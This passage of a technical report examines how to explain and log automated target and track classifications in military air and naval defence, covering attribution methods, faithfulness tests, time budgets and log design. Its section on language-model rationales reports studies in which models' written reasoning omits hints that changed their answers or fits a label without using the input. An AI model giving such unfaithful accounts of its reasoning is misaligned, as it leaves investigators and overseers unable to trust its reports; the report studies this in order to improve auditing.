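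The test was also easier than it looks, because the tree largely had to recover a definition it had already been given. The researchers used three geometric rules, such as whether the aircraft was closing and pointing at the fighter, to mark each segment as attacking or not, and then gave the tree the same rules as inputs. The definitions of hostile and suspicious also overlap, since an attacking military helicopter meets both.

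The inputs include no IFF or other evidence of allegiance, so a friendly fighter that flew straight at the aircraft could satisfy every condition for "hostile".

Bhutia and colleagues generated all the trajectories with motion models, 500 for each type, because no suitable public data existed. They limited airliner speeds to 75 to 105 m/s and fighter speeds to 50 to 390 m/s. Iran Air Flight 655 was flying at about 195 m/s, far above the airliner range but well within the fighter range. The published accuracy therefore gives little indication of how the classifier would label a real airliner at that speed. The researchers also note that the method handles only one target at a time and does not model deception.

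### Whether these methods should replace neural networks

A buyer could reasonably require readable methods and forbid neural networks where the inputs are a few well-defined measurements, such as speed, height and IFF replies. A network would need to be clearly more accurate there to justify losing a readable reason, and the plain tree's result on intent suggests that it may not be.

The case is much weaker for camera images and raw radar signals. Nobody can write a reliable rule that recognises a fighter from individual pixels, and Bayesian tables need a declaration as input, which another method must first extract from the image. The 2026 method combined the outputs of learned classifiers, so its results do not show that belief functions can work without neural networks. No study discussed here compares a complete rule-based system with a complete neural one on the same real tracks.

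Readable methods can also give overconfident results when they treat related pieces of evidence as independent. Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes conditional independence, which means that once the aircraft's identity is known, one piece of evidence gives no further information about another. If the ship in the worked example interrogated the aircraft twice and the software counted both silences in full, the odds that the aircraft is hostile would rise to 38, a probability of 97%. But a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will be silent both times, so the second silence adds almost no information.

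Every line of that log would match the calculation, but the answer would still be badly wrong. The 2009 edition of NATO's standard, *Identification Data Combining Process*, since superseded, has a chapter on fusion options for dependent sources. Ralston noted that a command network may hold earlier results from the same kind of sensor, but he ignored such correlations to keep his example simple. The log should record which sources the software treated as independent, so that a reviewer can challenge the assumption.

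Many inputs to these methods are themselves network outputs, such as the camera probabilities in Bodenmüller's system. The log can then show exactly how much the camera contributed, but not how much each part of the image influenced the network's score. Estimating that requires attribution methods.

The network's scores can also distort the calculation. The experimental US Air Force system reported 90% confidence but was right only 25% of the time, so its odds of 9 to 1 should have been 1 to 3. A fusion process that accepted such a score at face value would overstate the evidence 27-fold. Scores can also reflect the mix of training images. If 80% of the images showed fighters and 20% airliners, a fighter score of 0.8 may only reproduce that mix and carry no information about the aircraft. Software that treated the score as evidence would multiply the odds of a fighter by four, and then apply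 its own force mix on top.

A sensible design uses networks to interpret images and raw signals, and readable methods to combine their outputs with other evidence. Engineers should test each network's scores against known objects and correct them for the mix of object types in the training data before fusing them. The log entry should include both the original and corrected scores, so that an investigator who doubts the camera can remove its contribution and check whether the label changes.

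## Explaining a neural network's label

A neural network that scores a camera image 0.48 for "fighter" computes that score through millions of multiplications, none of which means anything to a reader on its own. Post-hoc methods estimate which parts of the image raised the score, mostly by working out how the score responds to changes in those parts. The result depends on settings that an engineer chooses, so the log entry has to include them.

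### Gradients and heatmaps

Gradient attribution calculates how much the score would change if one input value changed slightly. For a classifier that uses speed, the result might be +0.002 per m/s. For an image, it gives one number per pixel, which software can display as a heatmap.

A gradient covers only very small changes. If a missing IFF reply has already pushed the score to 0.99, nothing moves it much further, and the gradient can be close to zero for the evidence that mattered most. Integrated gradients, a refinement, starts from a baseline input b, such as a blank image, and moves in small steps to the real input x:

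attribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path from b to x

Here f is the score. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), the whole difference between the two scores.

Grad-CAM builds a heatmap from an image network's internal maps, which show where the network detected shapes. It weights each map by its effect on the label's score, adds the maps together and keeps only the positive values. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the maps are often 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide. The heatmap can pick out a ship's bow but is too coarse to pick out a harpoon on it.

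RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records the score each time. Regions that tend to be visible when the score is high appear bright. RISE needs no access to the network's internals, so a buyer can run it on a supplier's sealed classifier.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, applies RISE to a photograph of a whaling ship. The network gave 28% to "training ship", a civilian type, and 20% to "patrol boat", a military one. The heatmap for "training ship" highlighted the rigging, and the one for "patrol boat" highlighted the harpoon. In the paper's scenario, a submarine officer sees the bright patch, zooms in, recognises the harpoon and concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat.

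The companies picked the example image to illustrate the idea, and the interface is only a sketch. Both leading labels were wrong, although the heatmap for each made it look believable. The officer identified the ship correctly by looking at it.

For sonar, the same methods work on a spectrogram, an image of sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. *Explainable underwater target recognition models* (Xu, Jia and Qin, 2025) describes a study in which Grad-CAM highlighted propeller tones in a low-frequency network and the broadband noise of collapsing bubbles in a high-frequency one. *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (2026) combines such maps into a frequency profile for each class of ship. An investigator could compare a disputed label's map with the profile for its class. However, the profiles include only correct predictions, so they do not show what a typical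 mistake looks like.

One heatmap may not be enough for a sensor with several channels, such as a satellite camera that records many wavelengths. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) scored every combination of position and channel. It found that one heatmap and one list of channel weights could not replace the full grid of scores, so the log should keep the grid for those sensors.

### Shapley values

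Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the score:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and n is the number of inputs. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have baseline values. The result is the average amount that input i adds to the score, over every order in which software could switch the inputs from baseline to real values.

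Suppose a classifier uses only speed and IFF, and its score for "hostile" is 0.10 when neither input has its real value, 0.30 with only the real speed, 0.50 with only the real IFF result (no reply), and 0.90 with both.

| Order | Speed adds | Missing IFF adds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| IFF first | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
| Average | **0.30** | **0.50** |

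The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between 0.90 and 0.10. Speed alone would add 0.20, and missing IFF alone would add 0.40. The other 0.20 appears only when they occur together, and the method splits it equally between them. An entry containing just "speed 0.30, missing IFF 0.50" would not show this joint effect, so the entry should also store all four scores.

The baseline matters just as much. Suppose the aircraft was flying at 300 m/s and the engineer changes the baseline speed from 120 m/s to 280 m/s. The score might then be 0.25 with neither real value and 0.80 with only the missing IFF reply. The other two scores stay the same because both use the real speed. The attribution to speed is now (0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.075, and the attribution to the missing reply is (0.55 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.575. The share due to speed falls from 38% to 12%.

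Both answers match the classifier. The first explains why the classifier scored this aircraft differently from a slow one that replied, and the second compares the aircraft with a fast one that replied. If the log omits the baseline, the reader can't tell which comparison the numbers are based on.

Some baselines describe an aircraft that could not exist. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) replaces inputs with their training averages, but 43 of its 47 inputs are yes-or-no values that never equal their average. In the same way, if 90% of training tracks answered IFF, the baseline value would be 0.9, while a real track can only have 0 or 1. The network's score for such an input may be arbitrary.

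Related inputs cause a similar problem, because the calculation can combine a jet's real height with a helicopter's speed. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that treating inputs as independent produces erroneous explanations of radar image networks. *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025) addresses the same weakness in LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. A version of LIME that preserved the links between inputs matched the original system's decisions more closely, although that system allocated radar time rather than labelling tracks.

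Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so software usually samples them. The entry then needs to include the number of samples and the random seed.

### Counterfactuals and stored examples

A counterfactual states a change that would have produced a different label. In the example, an IFF reply would have lowered the score to 0.30, and a speed of 120 m/s would have lowered it to 0.50. If the threshold for "hostile" is 0.60, either change would have removed the label. An entry that gave only one of these changes would suggest that the label depended on that input alone.

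Anyone who has the classifier can check a counterfactual by running the changed input through it. But the software must consider only changes that could really happen. In an image, altering a few pixels imperceptibly may change the label, which reveals a weakness in the network but explains nothing about the aircraft.

Software can also list the training examples that most resemble the new input, usually by comparing the network's internal values for each. If the classifier assigns labels by a vote among the nearest examples, the list faithfully explains the label. For an ordinary network, the list shows only which examples the network represents similarly. Some example is always nearest, even when the training set contains nothing like the object, so the entry also needs each example's distance from the input.

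| Method | What the log entry would hold | Settings to store with it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | A positive or negative number for each measurement or pixel | Baseline, number of steps |
| Grad-CAM | A grid of weights for each leading class | Layer of the network |
| RISE | A heatmap for each leading class | Number and size of masks, fill value, random seed |
| Shapley values | Start 0.10; speed +0.30; missing IFF +0.50 | Baseline, the scores behind the values, any sampling |
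| Counterfactual | With an IFF reply: 0.30, below the threshold of 0.60 | Changes the software could try |
| Stored examples | Five nearest training images, with labels and distances | Version of the training set, measure of distance |

### Radar networks that recognise the background

Researchers have used attribution to study networks that label radar images of parked vehicles. The usual test set is MSTAR, a public American collection of images of ten military vehicle types, on which networks score about 99%. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) divided each image into the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding ground, known as clutter, and calculated Shapley values for these three regions in eight networks. They filled removed regions with faint noise because plain black would have resembled a shadow.

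Clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the attribution across the networks. The network with the highest clutter share labelled 98% of test images correctly, although the vehicle accounted for only 27% of its attribution.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained separate networks on full images, on images with the vehicle blanked out, and on the vehicle alone. He also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types. The results are averages of three training runs.

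| Accuracy, % | Full image | Background only | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

In new scenes, removing the background improved accuracy by 8 points. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, was no more accurate on full images from familiar scenes. When the vehicles were removed from the images, it was 4 to 6 points more accurate at naming them, a difference that an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown.

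Shaya's background-only networks show that the background contains enough information to identify many vehicles, but not that a network trained on full images uses that information. Li and colleagues measured this use directly, though the shares they report depend on the noise baseline. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their results together make a strong case that networks use the background.

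A programme can check labels routinely by logging the share of the attribution that falls inside the object's outline. *IRASNet* (2024) used Shapley-based values in a similar way to compare radar classifiers. A single low share may be harmless, but low shares on every label from one airfield suggest that the network has learned to recognise the airfield rather than the object.

### Tests of faithfulness

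The most common test of whether an explanation is faithful is to delete the inputs it ranks as important and measure how far the score falls. In the two-input example, replacing the missing reply with its baseline cuts the score from 0.90 to 0.30, and replacing the speed cuts it only to 0.50, which agrees with the Shapley ranking. For an image, software removes pixels in order of claimed importance and plots the score as it falls. A smaller area under the curve means the explanation ranked the important pixels higher.

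The result needs a comparison with deleting pixels in random order. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports an area under the deletion curve of 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for random order, over 200 images. Restoring pixels to a blurred image, where a higher area is better, gave 0.888 for Grad-CAM and 0.605 for random order.

Deleting part of an image can produce one unlike any the network was trained on. Shaya cites an earlier MSTAR experiment in which removing the clutter cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. Some of that drop may be due to the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than the loss of useful evidence.

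In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, the ranking of heatmap methods changed with the value used to replace pixels and with whether the test deleted or restored them. A supplier could therefore choose a test that its own method passes. The contract should fix the replacement value and the scoring before anyone runs the test.

Engineers can also test a heatmap by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers. This erases what the network learned about aircraft, so a faithful heatmap should change completely. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) cites an experiment in which some methods produced similar explanations for trained and randomised networks, which means those explanations mostly reflected the image. In the sign-language study, the heatmaps collapsed to a nearly even field, as they should, but passing this test rules out only the worst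 failures.

To check whether an explanation is stable, engineers change the input by no more than the sensor's normal error and recalculate the explanation. If the score stays at 0.90 but the main reason switches from IFF to speed, nobody should rely on that reason. If the score drops to 0.40, a faithful explanation ought to change too. The log should therefore store the change in the score with the change in the explanation.

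*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies individual pixels of a heatmap against small input changes. A stable heatmap is not necessarily faithful to the network, since a heatmap that never changed would be perfectly stable. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found a trade-off between stability and faithfulness. A method that altered regions of the image did best on deletion, a measure of faithfulness, while a gradient method was more stable and faster.

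A software update needs a different stability check. The freight study ran its model 20 times and compared the importance rankings for all 190 pairs of runs. If equally accurate versions of a track classifier have different main reasons for their labels, an explanation from one version is little help in predicting how the next will behave.

The most direct test of an explanation method uses a problem with a known answer. *Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Prediction for Trustworthy Decision-Making in Maritime* (2026) generated artificial data in which the researchers controlled which inputs mattered, and found that simple gradients reliably identified those inputs. The formula behind those data was much simpler than the function an image network computes. For a camera classifier, engineers could add a small bright mark to every training image of one class and check whether the heatmap highlights it.

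The tests used to judge explanations also need checking. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) found that one existing measure gave fully randomised explanations better scores than perfect ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some methods automatically pass any test of whether the attributions add up to the change in score. Both sets of Shapley values above would pass such a test, so it could not help anyone choose between their baselines.

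### What to log beside the explanation

An explanation gives the reasons for a score but does not show whether the score is calibrated, meaning it matches how often such labels prove correct. Where the log holds both an original and a corrected score, the entry should record which one the explanation describes. If a correction lowers 0.90 to 0.60, the Shapley values still add up to the original score, and a reader who doesn't know this will think the entry is wrong.

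Good calibration on familiar objects is weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB suggest that their network had probably not been trained on whaling ships, and they treat its low scores for one as a useful sign of uncertainty. The scores may not be low when an unknown object closely resembles a known one.

Viewing angle can also make a known object unfamiliar to the network. When Shaya held the amount of training data fixed, average accuracy on ATRNet-STAR was 57% at 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. At a 45° gap, accuracy on vehicle types with no training images at the test angle was 22.4% when no other type had such images either. It fell to 9.0% when most other types did have them, and the network labelled most images of the missing types as a type it had seen at that angle. Having training images from every angle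 for most aircraft can therefore make the classifier less accurate on the few that lack them. The entry should store the gap between the viewing angle and the nearest training angle for the chosen type and for its closest alternatives.

Disagreement between models is another warning sign. Rowe (2023), in *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence*, trained eight kinds of model to identify ship types from ten features of real AIS tracks, then altered the data by varying amounts. The models lost accuracy at different points, and in many of them the importance of each feature seemed to shift with every change. An enemy who manipulates data to fool one model may therefore not fool another.

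The score of one model, a random forest, fell only from 100% to 99.7%. A perfect starting score may mean the test tracks closely resembled the training tracks, so the model could do worse elsewhere. The data also included few military ships, which were among the hardest types to classify.

The log should store every model's label and score, along with how often the models disagree on ordinary tracks. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether a disagreement is unusual. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on the same data can share a fault. All eight radar networks that Li and colleagues examined used the background clutter when labelling targets.

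### Rationales written by language models

A language model can write a fluent paragraph about why a contact is hostile, but that paragraph is also an output of the model and may leave out whatever determined the label.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint from 39.7% of the time for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The average was 53.9% for hints in which somebody suggested an answer. An air defence operator would give a comparable hint by typing "probably an F-14" before asking for an assessment.

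In a separate keyword count, acknowledgements of hints appeared in about 87.5% of the models' intermediate reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A log that keeps only the final answer would lose most of these acknowledgements. Logs should therefore also keep the complete prompt and, if the supplier provides it, the intermediate text. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of scoring the same cases differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The questions also came from general knowledge and science tests, so the rates may not apply to tracks.

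Evidence from sonar is closer to track labelling. *UA-Bench* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2026) tested nine audio-language models on 2,600 simulated underwater sounds in 13 classes. Without special training for the task, the models identified between 2.0% and 13.1% of the sounds correctly, while random guessing would get 7.7%. If a model passed a first question about the type of source, the researchers asked it to explain its choice of class.

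The least accurate model, Gemma-4-12B, used terms that fitted its chosen label, and no competing terms, in 87.6% of its explanations. It refused 1,156 questions on the grounds that it had received no audio, which lowered its overall accuracy. But even of the 717 sounds it did explain, it identified only 51 (7%) correctly. Another model, MiDashengLM, scored 10.3% whether it received the recordings or silence of the same length. Terms that fit the label are therefore very weak evidence that a model used the sound.

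A different design makes the model state its evidence before the label. *From Signals to Evidence* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sonar system that reports features such as the propeller shaft's frequency and then derives the vessel's identity from that report. The system identified vessels accurately, but this result comes only from simulated recordings of four vessels. Stating the evidence first does not by itself prove that the evidence determined the label. An engineer could test this by changing the stated frequency and checking whether the identity changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a similar test, which inserts errors into a model's reasoning and measures their effect on what follows.

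Written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. Young cites the view that it may help people detect dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't exactly match the model's internal computation. In a log, it can suggest what an investigator should check. The log should store it in a separate field, marked as generated text, so that nobody mistakes it for a measured cause.

### Should a safety record include post-hoc explanations?

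HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB want the system to log all the information it gives the officer and every click, so that auditors can review the decision later. There are good reasons to include heatmaps in this log. An investigator can see from an image and a wrong label that the network failed, but a heatmap may show where to start looking. Heatmaps from thousands of entries can also reveal a pattern, such as the network relying on the background, that would look like chance in any one case. Any heatmap the officer saw should be logged even if it was misleading, because it was part of the information he or she had.

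There are serious objections to explanations of a neural network's label. Rowe calls attempts to find which parts of the network caused a surprising result "sometimes possible but unreliable". *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that LIME explains a substitute model, which may not behave like the original. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which compares methods for aerial and satellite images, notes that in real cases there is no correct explanation to check a method's explanation against.

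A false reason in a safety record can do more harm than a blank field. An investigator who reads the reason "harpoon" may stop looking for other causes. Suppliers also have an incentive to use methods that make their errors look understandable. If the log holds the input and the exact network, engineers with no commercial stake in the answer can calculate explanations later, using better methods.

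That argument is persuasive only if both the input and the network are preserved. A small interceptor may store neither, and a supplier may withdraw an old version of the network. An explanation saved at the time of the engagement could then be the only evidence of what affected the score.

A programme should give inputs and network versions priority for storage. It should always keep any explanation that appeared on a screen, marked as a record of what was displayed. Other explanations belong in a separate field for analysis, with their method, settings and test results. If a method failed its tests for the network version in use, that field should read "no tested explanation available".

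## Logging at the speed of combat

A missile that skims the sea gives a ship very little time to label it, let alone explain the label. The Earth's curve hides the missile from the ship's radar until it is close. In normal air, which bends radar waves slightly downwards, the radar can see it from a distance of about

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. With the radar at 16 m and the missile at 5 m, the distance is 25.7 km. A missile at 300 m/s covers that in 86 seconds, and one at 900 m/s in 29.

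### A time budget

The crew can use only part of that time. Suppose the ship must destroy the missile at least 3 km away. The radar needs 4 seconds to form a firm track, and the software needs 2 seconds to label it. An interceptor takes 2 seconds to launch and then averages 750 m/s. These figures are invented, and a programme can substitute its own.

| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
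|---|---|---|
| From the radar horizon to the ship | 85.7 | 28.6 |
| Last 3 km, too close to intercept | −10.0 | −3.3 |
| Interceptor's launch and flight to 3 km | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Forming a track | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Labelling it | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| **Left for the human decision** | **63.7** | **13.3** |

The faster missile flies three times as fast but leaves only about a fifth of the decision time, because most of the other steps take as long as before.

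Allowing for a second shot leaves even less time. If the crew needs 2 seconds to notice a miss and 6 seconds for another launch and flight, the first interceptor has to meet the fast missile 10.2 km out. Flying that far takes 13.6 seconds, which brings the total to 4.3 seconds more than the ship has, even if no time is allowed for a human decision. The ship would have to fire two interceptors together or detect the missile sooner.

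A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 m could in principle detect the same missile from 400 km away, more than seven minutes before impact at 900 m/s. The ship would then receive its first label over a data link, and the evidence for that label would be on the aircraft.

Crews have longer in other engagements. The captain of the Vincennes had nearly four minutes. With some future weapons, the whole engagement may last less than two. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, gave senators one such goal in May 2026, saying that a space-based interceptor could "hopefully" hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

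### Writing, computing and reading

Someone who calls logging "too slow" may mean that the software takes too long to write the entry or compute an explanation, or that a person takes too long to read the explanation.

A drive that writes 500 MB per second saves a 50 kB snapshot of the evidence in 0.1 milliseconds, during which the fast missile flies 9 cm.

Computing an explanation can take from a fraction of a millisecond to half an hour. Exact Shapley values for 20 inputs require 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, runs of the classifier, which take about 35 minutes at 2 milliseconds each. A graphics processor that handled 256 runs in 20 milliseconds would still take 82 seconds. An estimate from 2,000 samples takes 4 seconds at 2 milliseconds per run, and one gradient pass takes a few milliseconds.

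Using fewer samples saves time but makes the result less reliable. Cutting the number of samples from 2,000 to 100 reduces the wait to 0.2 seconds and makes the random error about 4.5 times as large. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which explained a text classifier using 200 samples, found that the words with the highest scores varied significantly with the random seed. On a ship, two runs on the same data could give different main reasons, such as "speed" on the first and "no IFF reply" on the second.

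Published timings come from other fields. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) timed explanations for a classifier that detects malicious circuits in computer chips. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested a gradient-based method on tables of data, and *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) used business data. All three also timed SHAP, a family of methods that calculate or estimate Shapley values.

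| Data | Method | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip circuits, five inputs | Gradient | 0.16 ms |
| Chip circuits, five inputs | SHAP, version for decision trees | 1.10 ms |
| Chip circuits, five inputs | LIME | 24.4 ms |
| Tables of data | AGOP-IxG | Under 1 ms |
| Tables of data | SHAP | About 33 ms |
| Text | Shapley estimate by sampling | About 3.47 s |
| Text | Network trained to predict the estimate | Under 50 ms |
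| Business data | LIME | About 0.1 s |
| Business data | SHAP | About 30 to 90 s |

The SHAP times differ by a factor of about 80,000, depending on the model, the version of SHAP and the computer. A contract that requires SHAP without setting a time limit therefore does not guarantee an explanation before an incoming missile hits. None of these times was measured on a shipboard processor that was also tracking aircraft.

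Gradients can also speed up Shapley estimates. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), a gradient-based version of SHAP gave stable results with two or three samples, while the ordinary version needed about 100. But the gradient version needs the model's gradients, which a supplier's sealed classifier may not provide. According to the chip study, simple gradient explanations are also only approximate near a decision boundary, where doubtful labels lie.

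The slowest step in using a short explanation is reading it. At about four words a second, a 12-word reason takes 3 seconds to read and a 60-word paragraph takes 15, which is longer than the decision time for the fast missile. If four such missiles appear together, reading a 12-word reason for each leaves the operator about one second to decide.

### Training a faster explainer

Engineers can do most of the computation before the engagement. They calculate explanations for many past inputs with a slow method, then train a second network to predict them. During operation, that network produces an explanation in one pass. This approach, called amortised explanation, achieved the time of under 50 milliseconds for text in the table.

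The training time does not grow with the number of explanations. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors for one image network. Compared with three slower methods, the time saved made up for the training after roughly 1,000 to 19,000 heatmaps. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that simulate physical processes, reports that this took between 11,000 and 370,000 explanations. A system with 10,000 label changes an hour would reach that second range in 1.1 to 37 hours.

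Speed is therefore a good reason to use a trained explainer, but the faithfulness of its explanations is harder to establish. *GRALIS* (2026) notes that engineers must retrain such an explainer for each new model and that its error is opaque. *GRAIL* (2026) describes an explainer for time-varying signals that, without information about position in the signal, learned only to output the average of its training explanations. An explainer like that on a ship would be fast but would give every track the same explanation.

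Banks face a similar deadline. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a money-laundering detection system that has 200 milliseconds to retrieve its data, score a payment and explain the score. It argues that anyone who uses such explanations must publish how far they depart from the model's behaviour, and reports a case in which its own measure of that gap "turned out to measure nothing". A navy should ask its supplier how far the system's explanations depart from the model's behaviour when tested on tracks.

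### Save first, explain later

Since saving the evidence takes so much less time than explaining it, the system can do the two separately:

1. As soon as the software assigns a label, it freezes a copy of the inputs, settings, classifier version and any random seed, and writes the log entry.
2. If a tested method can produce a short reason before a fixed deadline, such as 200 milliseconds, the display shows it. Otherwise the label appears without a reason, and the log records that.
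3. When the processor has spare capacity, it computes the full explanation from the frozen copy.

The frozen copy has to include the classifier's internal state. Some networks process a track one second at a time and carry values forward from earlier seconds, so the same final second of data can produce different scores depending on what came before it. An engineer who has only the last input may be unable to reproduce the label.

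Even if it waits until later, a ship may not have time to explain every label change. With 10,000 changes an hour and 4 seconds for each explanation, one processor would need 11 hours to explain an hour's labels. A gradient pass of 5 milliseconds for each would take only 50 seconds in total. The chip study suggests using gradients for a first look and SHAP for the cases they flag. For tracks, the slower method should cover every engagement, every score close to a threshold and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed because a confident wrong label may not trigger a flag.

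The quick method and the full calculation will sometimes disagree. The display may have shown "low and fast" when the full calculation later gives most of the weight to a missing IFF reply. The log should keep both results, and engineers should count how often they differ. If the main reason changes in a third of cases, the quick method's results are not good enough to show to an operator.

Deferred explanations come too late to help the person making the immediate decision, and they delay the discovery of faults. If a classifier is labelling friendly jets as missiles because of a bad camera, the crew needs to know before the next jet arrives. The ship's systems should therefore start generating the full explanations between engagements, not after the ship returns to port.

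### Buffers and overload

The labelling software should never have to wait for a drive to write a log entry. It can put each entry in a buffer, an area of fast memory, while a separate program moves the entries to permanent storage. A second buffer can hold the last minute of raw sensor data for every track, overwriting the oldest data. When a label changes or somebody orders an engagement, the software saves that minute of data to permanent storage.

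Suppose a mass attack makes the software relabel 500 tracks a second for 10 seconds, saving a 50 kB snapshot each time. This produces 250 MB of data. If other programs leave the log only 10 MB a second of the drive's write speed, 150 MB is still in the buffer when the burst ends, and clearing it takes another 15 seconds. That much data fits easily in memory, but a hit or a power failure as the burst ends would destroy 3,000 snapshots from the most important part of the battle.

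The software should therefore first write a short entry of about 2 kB with the label, scores, threshold and person or process responsible. For 500 tracks, these entries total 1 MB a second, well within the available 10 MB a second. The larger snapshots can follow in order of importance.

| Priority | What to save | What to do under overload |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orders to fire or hold, operators' actions, and short entries and snapshots for tracks under engagement | Keep everything |
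| 2 | Short entries for other label changes and dismissed warnings | Keep everything |
| 3 | Snapshots for other label changes | Crop images, then save fewer |
| 4 | Regular entries for tracks with stable labels | Write every 10 seconds instead of every second |
| 5 | Full explanations | Postpone |

A priority list that depends on labels can hide labelling errors. If the software saves less data on tracks labelled "friend", it will keep the least data on a missile that it has mistaken for a friendly aircraft. Saving full data for a few randomly chosen low-priority tracks reduces this problem. Each track also needs a limit on its share of the buffer, or an enemy could use a few decoys with unstable labels to displace data about other tracks.

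### What to send and what to keep aboard

During an engagement the data link has to carry tracks and orders, so most of the evidence must stay where it is stored. A short reason for a label could still fit in one 70-bit Link 16 word. It would take 51 bits: six to identify the main evidence from a list of 64 kinds, six for the strongest contrary evidence, seven for the score and 32 to identify the log entry. Allied navies would have to agree on the format.

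Moving the complete log is slow even in peacetime. Sending one day's 98.4 GB over a 10 Mbit/s satellite connection would take almost 22 hours. In Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025), the US Navy's data chief, Stuart Wagner, described masses of sensor data "languishing" aboard ships and aircraft. iHLS, summarising the same report, adds that it is often faster to move data physically than to transmit it. A removable drive may therefore be the best way to get the log from a ship to the engineers who study its labels.

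### When logging fails

A full or broken drive should not prevent a ship from defending itself. If the system did not fire at an incoming missile because it could not write a log entry, the crew might die. But if logging fails silently, investigators may later assume that nothing happened during a gap in the log.

The log needs a regular self-test, numbered entries and a warning on the watch officer's display. When a fault occurs, the system should switch to a second recorder with its own power supply, and save only the short entries if capacity is limited. Once the log recovers, it should record the gap, for example as "312 entries missing, 14:32:07 to 14:32:19". For a track under engagement, the ship could also send a 200-byte summary to another ship, using two Link 16 time slots.

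The rule can be stricter when there is more time. A programme might allow self-defence without a working log but require a commander's approval to keep using automatic labels for other engagements. It should settle the rule before deployment so that nobody has to invent it during an attack.

### The dispute over speed

The US Department of War (2026) states in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. This mostly concerns how fast the department adopts and updates AI, not how quickly a crew fires. The strategy orders measurements of deployment speed but gives no results.

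Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also wrote that the time to synchronise targeting in the region fell "from weeks to hours". These may be different tasks, but Stanley does not define when either period began or ended, or give an error rate. Neither figure shows how much time a crew would gain or lose by recording the evidence for an air track.

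Other governments want faster decisions too. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) quotes a Japanese plan to accelerate decisions with AI by 2027 and an Australian warning that adversaries who use AI may decide much faster. These are aims and expectations, but the military reasoning behind them is sound for the fast missile, where an extra 14-second approval would use up the whole decision time.

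Critics reply that people cannot properly check what they approve at such speed. Witnesses made this case on 16 September 2026 in Washington before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from human-rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none representing the armed forces or a manufacturer.

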